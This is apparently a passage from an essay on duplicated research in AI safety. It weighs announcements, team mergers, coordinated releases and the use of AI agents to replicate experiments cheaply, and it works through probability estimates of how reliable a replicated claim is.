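An announcement can also discourage people from working on a problem that needs them, just as Jenner was put off by expecting many others to work on the same problem. It would do less harm if the team also stated how far the work had got and which questions they did not plan to answer. Bussmann's comment on the first Matryoshka post came close to this, and it led to a joint paper.

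Merging prevents more duplication than any other remedy, but it can also remove the check that separate teams provide on each other's results. Two teams that merge at the start will probably have one code base and one set of tests. *The road not taken* finds a similar trade-off among firms, where a merger reduces both duplication and the variety of projects. The Matryoshka teams merged at a better time, after each had published its own results and the field already had two separate tests of the idea.

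When two teams coordinate their releases, as they did for inoculation prompting, their studies stay separate. Going by Hill and Stein's figures for papers released less than a month apart, neither team should lose many citations. Coordinating doesn't save any work, though, and a third team can still scoop both. The evidence for it in AI safety is one success, and an agreement that broke down would be less likely to be mentioned in a paper.

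### If AI agents can repeat the experiments

Accidental duplication is appealing partly because it checks a result with no extra effort. The second team was trying to make a discovery, whereas a deliberate replication takes skilled people away from new work. AI agents that write code and run experiments could greatly reduce the time researchers spend on deliberate replication.

In the earlier example, an independent check that takes as many resources as one project is worth doing when seven projects depend on the claim. If an agent could do the check with a tenth of the resources, one dependent project would be enough to justify it. It would then make sense to replicate almost any result before building on it, without waiting for a second team to find the same thing by chance.

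AI agents seem well suited to catching programming errors and results that depend on a lucky random seed. Two teams that unknowingly do the same study also catch these, but they can't plan how their studies differ. Agents could change the language model, the data and the metric one at a time to find out which of them a result depends on.

The drawback is that one agent may make the same mistake in every replication. Suppose that many repeated runs find every true effect and remove every false positive except those from a shared flaw, which lets 10 percent of false claims pass. A claim that passes is then true with probability 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, compared with 0.94 for two independent studies. A thousand runs by the same agent could therefore be worth less than one study by a separate team. Agents from several companies would help if they make different mistakes, but that is not a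 safe assumption.

People would still have to investigate failed replications. In the example, one positive and one negative study leave the claim at even odds, so someone has to find out whether the paper or the agent is wrong. Researchers could estimate how often the agent is wrong by testing it on a mix of sound papers and papers with known errors. Agents outside a company also can't repeat experiments on models whose activations the company keeps private.

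Experiments that take less time and computing may also make races more common. If agents let a team finish in days, more teams can try a popular problem, and each has more reason to fear that another is about to post the answer. Teams would then use some of the computing time saved on each project to duplicate one another's work.

An AI agent can replicate a result only after somebody has found it. Until then, a second team is useful because the first may fail, however cheap replication becomes. On an easy problem, where a second team adds only 0.09 to the chance of success, its main value is in checking the first team's result, which an agent may soon do for less money. On a problem that each team has a 0.3 chance of solving, the second team is still worth having for its own attempt.
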